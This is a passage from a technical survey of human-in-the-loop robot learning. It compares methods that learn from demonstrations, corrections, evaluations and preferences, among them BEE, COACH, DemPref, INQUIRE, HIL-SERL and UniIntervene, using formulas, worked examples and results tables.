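A correction can also be reliable in one respect and arbitrary in another. A person guiding a charger into a phone may always move one joint the same way but another differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences in consistency to set how closely the robot should follow the person.

As in Res-HIL, a frozen policy proposes an action and a small network adjusts it. A separate correction model learns how people change such proposals. For each component $j$ of the action, it predicts the corrected value $\hat a_j$ and its usual spread $\sigma_j$. The robot's action $a$ should then satisfy

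$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ is the number of components. Within this limit, the policy maximises the critic's estimate while staying fairly close to the original proposal. The weight of the limit adapts to the state, and is near zero where the policy already agrees with the predicted correction.

In the phone-charging data, the spread differed about threefold between the most and least consistent joints. Because the formula squares the spread, the same departure from the person's movement counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one. However, a person may be inconsistent in a direction because they found it difficult, not because it is unimportant. BEE then gives the robot more freedom where it needs better guidance.

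Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that start from the same frozen policy. RLT replaces the policy's proposals with human corrections in its training data. DSRL steers the frozen policy by choosing the random noise from which it generates actions, and cannot use corrections.

| Task | Starting policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
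| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Each method had 90 attempts on each real task and 45 in simulation, including about 20 recorded beforehand for BEE and RLT. For phone charging and cloth, success covers only the final precise phase. RLT is the more relevant comparison because both it and BEE learn from corrections. Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of RLT because it has no public code. Their version reached 96.7% on phone charging with about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage on that task is mainly speed.

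On phone charging, corrections again damaged a good policy when DAgger imitated them directly, reducing its success rate from 90.0% to 63.3%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced BEE's correction model with direct imitation of the raw corrections, the robot also learned to hang the snack packet much less well. Using a single limit for all directions worked as well as BEE on phone charging but much worse on the snack packet.

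These results seem to conflict with Res-HIL, where removing the imitation loss severely hurt performance. But Res-HIL balances imitation against a task reward, so the critic can override a poor correction, whereas DAgger learns only from the corrections. Res-HIL's operators also steered a single arm with a 3D mouse, which is much easier than controlling a humanoid's whole body. Direct imitation is therefore a reasonable starting point for a simple arm, while a robot that is awkward to control needs a way to assess the corrections first. BEE's assessment of corrections is least reliable where people have made few of them, and Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work.

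## When to use evaluation, and how to choose the next kind of input

Corrections become unreliable when a robot is hard to control, but a person can judge an attempt without touching the controls. The Cycle-of-Learning still puts evaluation after demonstrations and interventions. Whether it should come that late depends on the form of the evaluation and on how much the robot can already do.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

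The most immediate form is a running score. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the robot act and signals "good" or "bad" at any moment. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict these scores by supervised learning, minimising

$$\sum_i \big(\hat H(s_i,a_i) - h_i\big)^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the person's score for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The robot then takes whichever action has the highest predicted score. Unlike a critic, $\hat H$ doesn't add up future rewards, because TAMER assumes that the person already had the consequences in mind when scoring.

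Scores arrive late, so TAMER spreads each one over several recent actions. If people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react and the robot takes ten actions a second, a score could refer to any of about six actions. Waytowich later helped develop Deep TAMER, which uses a deep network to learn from images. Deep TAMER learned to play an Atari bowling game from 15 minutes of human feedback.

A success label records whether a whole attempt succeeded, and it can serve directly as the reward at the last step, as in RECAP. A rating from 1 to 10 is more detailed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratings to train a reward model to predict rewards that add up to the person's rating over a stretch of behaviour.

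With preferences, the person says only which of two attempts was better. The usual model of this choice is the Bradley-Terry formula,

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}} ,$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to attempt $\xi$, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the person picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$, a difference in reward of 3 means that the person should choose the better attempt 95% of the time. For a difference of 0.1 the figure is 52%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning or a planner then looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward.

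The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Comparisons can therefore teach the robot that one insertion was better than another without showing whether either was good enough. This is a reason to collect success labels as well before deciding that training can end.

### The same action can earn praise and then blame

People tend to judge an action against what they have come to expect from the robot. Suppose it touches the memory-module slot at an angle, once on the first morning and again a week later. With invented but plausible numbers:

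| | Chance of success after the angled touch, $Q$ | Usual chance of success from the same state, $V$ | Advantage, $Q - V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First morning | 15% | 5% | +0.10 |
| A week later | 60% | 90% | −0.30 |

The angled touch is more likely to end well in the second week, since the robot has become better at recovering from it. It still deserves a negative evaluation because the robot's usual behaviour has improved even more.

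This causes trouble for TAMER, which treats every score as a measurement of the same fixed quantity. If the person praised the angled touch 30 times (+1 each) and has since criticised it 10 times (−1 each), the average score is +0.5. Unless the model gives newer scores more weight, it keeps recommending the angled touch until the criticisms outnumber the praise.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and co-workers introduced in 2017, treats the score as an estimate of the advantage. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem, says that a policy improves if its weights move in the direction

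$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

COACH puts the person's score $f$ in place of the advantage, so each score changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Early praise makes the angled touch more likely, and later blame makes it less likely. The two don't conflict, because each score changes only the policy that the person was watching.

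This also explains why people stop praising a robot that has become reliable. Once the robot always takes the best available action, that action is no better than its usual behaviour, so its advantage is zero. Withholding praise is then correct feedback in this sense, and under COACH a score of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

MacGlashan and co-workers tested the assumption by having online volunteers train a virtual dog. The dog's final attempt was the same in every group, but volunteers tended to give it positive feedback if the dog had been improving and negative feedback otherwise. The researchers also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

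However, a COACH score applies to the policy the robot had when the score was given, so the robot can't simply reuse last week's scores, whereas demonstrations remain useful throughout training. Comparisons also stay valid for longer than scores. A straight approach to the slot is better than an angled one both on the first morning and a week later, so a reward model can learn from both answers.

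The Cycle-of-Learning uses its scores to train the policy and the critic and to correct a lasting reward model. If people score as COACH assumes, +0.10 and −0.30 can't both be the reward for the same action, and the reward model will converge to a meaningless average. Collecting scores late reduces this problem because the robot's skill is changing more slowly by then, and asking for comparisons would reduce it further.

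### The case for waiting, and the exceptions

A beginner's attempts are nearly all failures, so labelling them teaches very little. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, a correct success label carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

| Success rate | Information per label |
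|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

This supports giving the robot some demonstrations first, but not saving success labels for the end. Success labels are most useful in the middle of training, because they provide as little information when the robot nearly always succeeds as when it nearly always fails.

Comparisons have the same weakness at the start. Someone choosing between two attempts that both miss the slot by a hand's width will answer almost at random. Comparisons are more useful later, because one success can still be faster or gentler than another. RECAP's T-shirt policy was already reliable but could still improve in this way.

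A person can judge attempts at a task without being able to perform it. This is another argument for late evaluation, since evaluation can improve the robot after the teacher has nothing better to demonstrate, but it is also the best argument for using evaluation first. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table. Every demonstration stops short of the goal, but the person can easily compare two attempts that reach it.

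Evaluation can work from the beginning if the robot can easily get a lot of practice. In 2017 Paul Christiano and co-workers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, without demonstrations. Even clumsy early attempts evidently differed enough for people to rank them. Unlike a simulator, though, a physical robot can't run for as long as necessary between questions.

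Success labelling doesn't need its own stage either. RECAP collects outcome labels while people are still correcting the robot. A success label takes only a few seconds to give, so there's little reason not to collect them during the intervention stage.

### Demonstrations before preferences

The best-developed argument for a particular order is for collecting demonstrations before comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and then refines the estimate with comparison questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, improved how the method chooses questions and argued that this order is optimal.

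DemPref assumes that the reward for an attempt is a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. For an arm reaching past an obstacle, the features might be its average distances from the goal, the table and the obstacle. The robot knows how to measure these but not how much the person cares about each, so it keeps a probability distribution over the weights $\omega$. Demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_L$ set the initial distribution,

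$$b^0(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\beta^D\,\omega\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

where $\beta^D$ says how far to trust them. Bıyık and colleagues generally set it to only 0.02. The robot then shows two attempts, the person picks one, and the distribution shifts towards weights that would have made this choice likely.

To choose a question $Q$, the robot calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer $q$:

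$$I(\omega; q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking about 24.9 versus 25.1 would split the range in half, but a passenger can't tell the two apart, so both terms are close to one bit and nearly cancel. An older rule, volume removal, considers only how unpredictable the answer is, so one of its optimal questions is a comparison between an attempt and itself.

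A small example shows why demonstrations should come first. Suppose a robot learning to insert a memory module can receive one demonstration and ask one question. It must find out whether to approach high or low, move fast or slowly, and press gently or firmly, which makes eight equally likely possibilities, or three bits. A demonstration recorded without force readings provides two bits, the height and the speed. If the robot asks its question afterwards, it asks about force and learns all three bits. If it has to ask first, it has no basis for choosing among the three questions, so two times out of three it asks about something the demonstration would have shown. It then learns an average of 2.33 bits.

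The general proof has the same two parts. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose a better question after seeing the demonstration. The proof holds for a single question. For a series, it assumes that questions picked one at a time after a demonstration give the robot at least as much information in total as the questions it would have picked without one. That is likely but not guaranteed, because the best first question isn't always part of the best set.

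The proof also assumes that demonstrations are passive, meaning that the person would show the same thing before and after the questions. DISEIL breaks this assumption by requesting demonstrations of particular failures. A person who has just answered ten questions about gentle and firm pressing might also demonstrate the pressing more carefully.

In simulation, one demonstration saved a lot of questions. These are the numbers of questions needed to reach the same accuracy about the weights:

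| Task | With one demonstration | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with an arm | 10 | 20 |

Three demonstrations worked better than one on the spacecraft task and, for the first few questions, on the driving task, but they slowed learning on the arm task. Good demonstrations were harder to produce there, and three poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. Bıyık and colleagues also simulated giving one demonstration before or after up to 15 questions on four tasks, and report that DemPref learned more efficiently than the alternatives they tried.

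Fifteen people then trained a real arm in two ways, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the robot trained with questions did the task better, and they preferred that system. They didn't find it significantly easier to use, partly because the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question. Counting only demonstrations and answers leaves out this wait, which adds up to more than 11 minutes for 15 questions.

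This study used the older volume-removal questions. In later tests, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. However, *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that even informative questions can seem arbitrary and mislead people about what the robot has learned.

### Combining all three inputs

Mehta and Losey train one reward model on demonstrations, corrections and preferences by turning each into a comparison. The model learns to prefer a demonstration to slightly distorted copies of it, a correction to both the robot's original movement and distorted copies of the correction, and the attempt a person chose to the one they rejected. The loss is just the sum

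$$L = L_{\text{demonstrations}} + L_{\text{corrections}} + L_{\text{preferences}} .$$

A planner then finds the movement with the highest predicted reward, so there is no trial-and-error practice.

In the first simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup either close to a table or around a laptop. Every version of the method received six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences gave better results than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. This is good evidence for mixing kinds of input. However, the budget counted inputs rather than effort, and choosing between two attempts is much less work than guiding an arm through a whole task.

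Mehta and Losey then repeated the two-two-two mixture with 15 people and a real arm. The mixture did better than all three alternatives on a task that involved keeping the arm away from the person, and it clearly beat two of them on the other two tasks. The alternatives used different learning algorithms as well as different inputs, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from the mixture.

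The default order of inputs was demonstration, correction, preference, which is also the Cycle-of-Learning's order. Mehta and Losey took this order from the DemPref proof and didn't test it against any other. One detail of their study does suggest that people find it natural to demonstrate before correcting. With two of the alternative methods, participants could switch to correcting short stretches after two demonstrations, but they kept demonstrating the whole task because the robot was still so far from what they wanted.

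A later simulation showed how more preferences can make a robot perform worse. When DemPref was given all three features that mattered to its simulated users, it did better than Mehta and Losey's method, which had to learn the reward from scratch. When one feature was missing, DemPref's performance fell as more preferences came in, because it fitted every answer using only the other two. The robot needs a reward model that can represent what the person is judging, which postponing evaluation wouldn't provide.

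Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback across ten environments, including walking figures, a robot arm and highway driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which score a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups. The last two generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming figure. When feedback was noisy, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

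Combining kinds of feedback produced mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind on one running figure, but on a walking figure it was no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse. These results may differ from Mehta and Losey's because their robot had six inputs, while Metz and colleagues used 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback. With so much data, one kind can probably cover most of what the others would add. At four seconds each, 10,000 judgments would take a person 11 hours.

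That comparison used simulated feedback on behaviour from many points in the training of expert policies, and each reward model learned from all of it before the new policy began training. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of feedback is best for a policy that is just starting to learn.

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of demonstration, intervention and evaluation. With a budget as small as Mehta and Losey's, two inputs of each kind, an experiment could test all six orders, plus a seventh group that mixes the inputs throughout. For now, the evidence for the full sequence comes from separate findings about pairs of inputs.

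### Choosing the next input by information and cost

The robot can also work out which input would help most at each point, instead of following a fixed order. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets it choose among a demonstration, a correction, a preference and a yes-or-no verdict on one attempt.

INQUIRE puts these kinds of input on the same scale by treating each as a choice from a set of possible attempts. A demonstration selects one attempt over all others, and a preference selects one of two. For each kind of input, the method calculates how much information the best available question should provide about the reward weights, then divides that amount by the logarithm of the input's cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a verdict.

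For example, before the robot has learned any of the three unknowns about inserting a memory module, a demonstration provides two bits and a preference provides one. A verdict on whether an attempt is right in every respect provides $H(1/8)$, or 0.54 bits, because it has a one-in-eight chance of being "yes". After one demonstration, only the force is unknown. Another demonstration would add nothing, but a verdict would now provide a full bit because it has an even chance of being "yes".

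| Input | Information | Divided by cost | Divided by log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *At the start* | | | |
| Demonstration | 2 bits | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| Preference | 1 bit | 0.100 | 0.43 |
| Verdict | 0.54 bits | 0.109 | 0.34 |
| *After one demonstration* | | | |
| Demonstration | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 1 bit | 0.100 | 0.43 |
| Verdict | 1 bit | 0.200 | 0.62 |

With the logarithm, the robot requests a demonstration and then an evaluation, but it would request an evaluation first if it simply divided by cost.

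Dividing by the logarithm of the cost favours inputs with high costs, because a demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict but the logarithm of its cost is less than twice as large. It also makes the result depend on the unit of cost. If the unit were four times as large, the costs of a demonstration, a preference and a verdict would be 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the verdict's score at the start would be 2.4, against 1.2 for the demonstration. The robot would then choose differently even though the task and the person were the same. Dividing by the cost itself avoids this. DemPref instead subtracts the cost and stops asking when the best question is worth less than it costs. This requires measuring bits and human effort on the same scale.

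Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems. When every type of input was assumed to take the same effort, it selected one demonstration and then switched to preferences on all three problems that allowed demonstrations, though on one of them it occasionally returned to demonstrations. On the fourth problem, it selected corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then preferences. This supports late evaluation better than the teaching analogy does, because the algorithm was not programmed to leave evaluation until last.

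The pattern is weaker under realistic costs. With the four different costs, INQUIRE chose verdicts more often, and on one problem it chose them from the start. It also never chose corrections on the three problems where demonstrations were available, at least when costs were equal. Interventions can still be useful, because much of their value lies in showing the policy how to recover from mistakes. INQUIRE doesn't count that value, since it measures only what an input reveals about the reward.

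INQUIRE learned better than DemPref on average, most clearly when every question had to start from the same state. In that case a second demonstration is nearly a copy of the first, but DemPref always asked for three demonstrations. Fitzgerald and colleagues compared INQUIRE with the older version of DemPref, which chooses its questions by volume removal, so some of the difference may come from better questions rather than a better choice of input.

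The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the results overstate the usefulness of verdicts in particular. If a person gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a verdict whose two outcomes are equally likely provides $1 - H(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits, instead of 1 bit. Small mistakes matter less in a demonstration, because a slightly clumsy one still shows most of the task.

### When approval is enough

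ASkDAgger, which Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, developed for robots with ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, lets the robot's own plan determine what the person has to do. When the robot is unsure, it shows where it intends to pick something up and put it down. The person can respond in three ways:

- **Validation.** The plan is right, so the person approves it. The robot carries it out and stores it as a demonstration.
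- **Relabelling.** The plan is wrong for this instruction but right for another. If the robot was told to insert the red bolt and aims for the green one, the person changes the label to "green", and the plan becomes a correct example for that instruction.
- **Annotation.** The person marks the right places to pick and place. This also follows a relabelling, because the original instruction still needs a correct answer.

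The robot adjusts its threshold for asking to meet a target the user chooses, such as asking about 90% of the plans that would fail. It also asks about some plans at random, even when it is confident, to check whether its confidence is justified. If it asks about 20% of plans at random, the threshold only has to catch 87.5% of the plans that would fail, because $0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.125 = 0.9$.

In four simulated packing and sorting tasks, ASkDAgger did as well as or better than SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with far fewer annotations. Its advantage was clearest with objects never mentioned in the training instructions. The robot had sometimes picked up these objects by mistake, and relabelling had turned those mistakes into training examples.

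The saving in human effort depends on how one counts it. Luijkx and colleagues timed each response in a 45-minute recording of a real arm putting bolts into a model engine:

| Response | The person's response alone | Including resetting, planning and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 3.7 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Relabelling | 7.5 seconds | about 8 seconds |
| Annotation | 7.0 seconds | about 40 seconds |

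Approving a plan takes about half as long as annotating one, but if the person has to wait for the robot either way, approval saves only 3 seconds in 40. Relabelling takes little time when waiting is included, because the robot never carries out the relabelled plan. When Luijkx and colleagues recalculated their simulation results with approval weighted the same as annotation, ASkDAgger's advantage on familiar objects disappeared. With all three responses weighted equally, it required the most human effort of the methods compared to train on those objects, though it still did better on unfamiliar ones.

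In the later part of the bolt experiment, the robot learned mostly from approved plans. The person had moved from demonstrating to evaluating because the robot's plans had become good enough to approve, not because anyone had scheduled the change. The quality of the plans is probably a better guide to when to switch than a fixed number of demonstrations, but using it requires that the person can see the robot's planned action before it moves. This is easy when the plan is a pick-up point marked on an image and much harder when the robot makes ten small gripper movements a second.

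### Letting a classifier give the verdict

A person doesn't have to give every success label. Luo and colleagues use a classifier to label success during practice, and PACT estimates progress from demonstrations the person has already provided.

Small error rates matter a great deal at the beginning. Suppose a classifier checks the camera image at each of 100 steps and wrongly reports success in 0.1% of the images that show no success. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a failed attempt is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. Assume also that the classifier never misses a real success:

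| Robot's true success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% |

A robot early in training would therefore get most of its rewards for failures. Starting with demonstrations or interventions helps because it raises the share of real successes before the robot relies on the classifier. Requiring several positive images in a row also removes isolated errors, but it does little about a half-seated module, which looks much the same in every image.

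The low figure in the last row may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant, and reinforcement learning may make the failures that fool the classifier more common. The person's time is best spent reviewing the attempts that the classifier has accepted. In the example with a 5% success rate, nearly two in three accepted attempts are false successes, compared with one in eleven attempts overall.

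## Reducing human control over the course of training

A robot that will eventually work alone has to practise with less and less help. The trainer can decide in advance how quickly to reduce the help, let a human step in less often as mistakes become rarer, or have software make the corrections instead.

### Schedules set in advance

The variant of DAgger in which the expert and the robot share control follows a schedule of this kind. In round $i$ the robot runs

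$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i ,$$

so at each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the robot's current policy acts otherwise. Ross and colleagues suggest $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is 0.5, the expert takes every step in round 1, half of them in round 2, a quarter in round 3 and an eighth in round 4. The first policies have little data to learn from, and without the expert their mistakes would fill the training set with states that a better policy never visits.

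The theory requires the expert's share $\beta_i$, averaged over all rounds, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The main guarantee requires the stricter condition $\beta_i \le (1-\alpha)^{i-1}$ for some constant $\alpha$ independent of the task's length.

| Schedule | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Average over 20 rounds | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5^{\,i-1}$ | 6% | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 10% | Both |
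| $0.9^{\,i-1}$ | 66% | 39% | 14% | 44% | Both |
| $1/i$ | 20% | 10% | 5% | 18% | Average only |
| Always 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Neither |

The conditions exist because the guarantee concerns states that the robot reaches by itself. If the expert takes each step with probability 1%, it acts at least once in $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of 100-step attempts, and one well-timed action can change the rest of the attempt. The expert's share of steps drops below 1% in round 8 with $p = 0.5$, but not until round 101 with $1/i$.

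Ross and colleagues found that dropping the expert's control entirely after the first round often works best. The schedule also saves less work than it seems to, because the expert still has to label every state. It doesn't adjust to the robot's progress either, so with $p = 0.5$ the robot has almost full control by round 5, whether or not it has learned anything.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the learner more control as performance improves. A fixed guide policy acts for the first $h$ steps of each attempt, and a learner policy acts for the rest and improves by reinforcement learning. At first $h$ covers the whole attempt. It shrinks whenever the two policies together reach a set level of performance, until the learner acts alone. The guide can be a policy cloned from demonstrations or a hand-written program, so no person has to operate the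 controls during training.

The guide would first bring the memory module to the mouth of the slot and leave only the final push to the learner. Later, the guide would stop a few centimetres away, and the learner would have to align the module before making the final push, which it had already learned.

A combination lock shows how much a guide can reduce trial and error. Suppose the lock has 20 positions, each with two settings, and opens only if all 20 are right. Random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a guide sets the first 19 correctly, the learner finds the last setting in two tries on average. The guide can then leave one more position at a time to the learner, working backward, for a total of about 40 tries. Uchendu and colleagues use a lock of this kind to show that the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the task under simple random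 exploration, but only polynomially with a suitable guide.

A suitable guide doesn't have to choose good actions, but it does have to visit the right states. At every step $t$ and in every state $s$ (described by its relevant features), it must satisfy

$$\frac{d_t^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_t^{\pi^g}(s)} \le C ,$$

where $d_t$ is the probability of being in that state, $\pi^*$ is now the best possible policy and $\pi^g$ is the guide. If the best policy passes through a certain state 10% of the time and $C$ is 5, the guide has to pass through it at least 2% of the time. A guide that always approaches the slot from the wrong side fails this test, however smoothly it moves.

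### HIL-SERL: helping when the robot needs it

In HIL-SERL, the method behind the memory-module results, Luo and colleagues let the operator decide how quickly to reduce intervention. The system keeps the 20 to 30 initial demonstrations in one dataset and everything that happens during practice in another, and it adds corrections to both. Because training draws equally on the two datasets, human actions keep influencing the policy long after the person has stopped intervening.

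The operator intervened often at first and less as the policy improved. Luo and colleagues measured the intervention rate, which is the share of steps in each attempt under human control, and averaged it over 20 attempts at a time. On the tasks they plotted, the rate eventually reached 0%. The corrections also became shorter. Training with HG-DAgger used the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions per attempt, but the intervention rate did not fall consistently.

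After training, the HIL-SERL policies succeeded in all 100 tests on each of 12 tasks. Eleven tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The imitation baselines averaged 49.7%. The baseline was HG-DAgger on ten tasks, where it averaged 54.2%, and plain behavior cloning on the other two, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where corrections were impractical. The 49.7% average is usually reported as HG-DAgger's score, though it includes both methods.

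How much the corrections matter depends heavily on the task. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on flipping the object and 0% on fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms. Flipping therefore needed no corrections that could be reduced during training, but the robot never got started on the panel without them.

Luo and colleagues give some practical advice on when to intervene:

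- Step in when the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from, or when it is stuck in a habit that would take a long time to unlearn.
- Make a specific correction, then let the robot explore.
- Don't keep taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training.

Long rescues worsen the problem that PACT corrects, in which the critic credits the robot's mistakes with the success that follows a takeover, and this can make training unstable. The advice to avoid long rescues is hard to follow at first because an untrained robot often needs them, and Luo and colleagues say their own early interventions were long and sparse. Presumably the harm comes from continuing to intervene this way as training goes on.

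### UniIntervene: software that notices a lack of progress

HIL-SERL requires a person to watch every attempt. *UniIntervene* (June 2026) assigns most of the corrections to a learned system. Like the robot-gated methods, the system monitors each attempt for trouble, but it calls on a second policy before it calls on a person.

The system first needs a measure of progress, which comes from a value model trained on recorded attempts. The training labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. On held-out insertion attempts, the model's predictions averaged 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures.

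A low value alone is a poor reason to intervene, since even a good attempt has a low value at the beginning. UniIntervene therefore looks at the trend. If $V_t$ is the value at step $t$ and $\Delta V_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$ is the latest change, the stagnation score is

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big).$$

The bracket is the amount by which progress fell short of an expected 0.005 per step. The sum covers the last eight steps and gives recent ones more weight. A sigmoid function turns a network's prediction of $R_t$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the system intervenes at 0.5 or above. Suppose the value is now 0.3:

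| Last eight steps | $R_t$ | After the sigmoid | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rose by 0.02 at every step | −0.060 | 0.485 | No |
| Seven rises of 0.02, then a drop of 0.05 | −0.011 | 0.497 | No |
| No change at all | +0.020 | 0.505 | Yes |

The score tolerates a brief setback during otherwise good progress but not a complete standstill. The results are all close to 0.5 because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the rule depends only on whether $R_t$ is positive. The factor $(1-V_t)$ is meant to make the system more tolerant near the end of the task, but it can't change the sign of $R_t$, so by the formula alone it never affects the decision. The trained system may behave differently, since its trigger also learns from examples of declines, plateaus and sudden drops.

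When the system decides to intervene, it chooses a target state for the robot using a memory of earlier situations, each paired with a higher-value state that the robot reached a little later in the same attempt. The memory holds 120 such pairs, selected from about 41,000 candidates. The system finds the stored situation most similar to the current camera image and instruction, and uses its later state as the target. A recovery policy, trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of the robot moving from lower-value to higher-value states, then produces eight actions towards the target. A person can still take over if this fails or looks dangerous.

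The tests covered five tasks, including the memory module, on one robot arm:

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under human control during training | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Success rate without help | 81% | 88% |

The abstract reports the second improvement as 8.6%, which is relative to 81%, so the absolute difference is 7 percentage points. With 20 test attempts per task, that means 88 successes in 100 instead of 81, which could be chance. The drop in human control is much better supported because it appeared on every task and comes from three training runs.

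A follow-up from the same laboratory supports this reading. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran the older methods again on five tasks, three of them shared with the first study, and tested each policy 60 times per task:

| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
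| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene again needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, but it no longer succeeded more often. Lin and colleagues think this is because its recovery policy stays fixed during training and so doesn't cover all the failures that arise as the policy being trained changes.

The new version learns during training when to give control to the robot's policy, to a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, or to a program that carries out the task from estimated object positions. The system receives a small penalty for using the controller or the program, which encourages it to stop using them.

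### AutoSERL: corrections from one demonstration

Liu et al. needed neither a learned value nor a memory of failures. Their system, AutoSERL, works from a single demonstration and two rules:

1. A window slides forward along the demonstrated path as the attempt goes on. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner brings the robot to within 5 mm of it.
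2. If the robot makes almost no headway along the path for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.

Liu et al. compared how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL had to train to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests. AutoSERL took no longer than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. It learned to hang a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but took 8 minutes to learn to insert a USB plug, compared with 6. The starting positions did not vary in these tests, which suits AutoSERL because it follows one recorded path. A person still labelled each attempt as a success or failure during training.

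The comparison by Lin and colleagues showed a weakness of relying on a single demonstrated path. When the gripper closed without catching a ring, AutoSERL returned the arm to the path and continued without it. A person had to intervene in such attempts, and in the towel-folding task a person controlled the robot for 34% of the steps.

### Getting more from a short period of human help

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the human operator but shortened the time the robot needed one. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the robot first reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task.

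The method learns a reference policy and its value from successful human experience. It also learns which actions are close enough to what people do in a given state, and treats the two groups differently:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} B(s) + \Delta A(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is close to human actions,} \\ B(s) - c - \lVert a - a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

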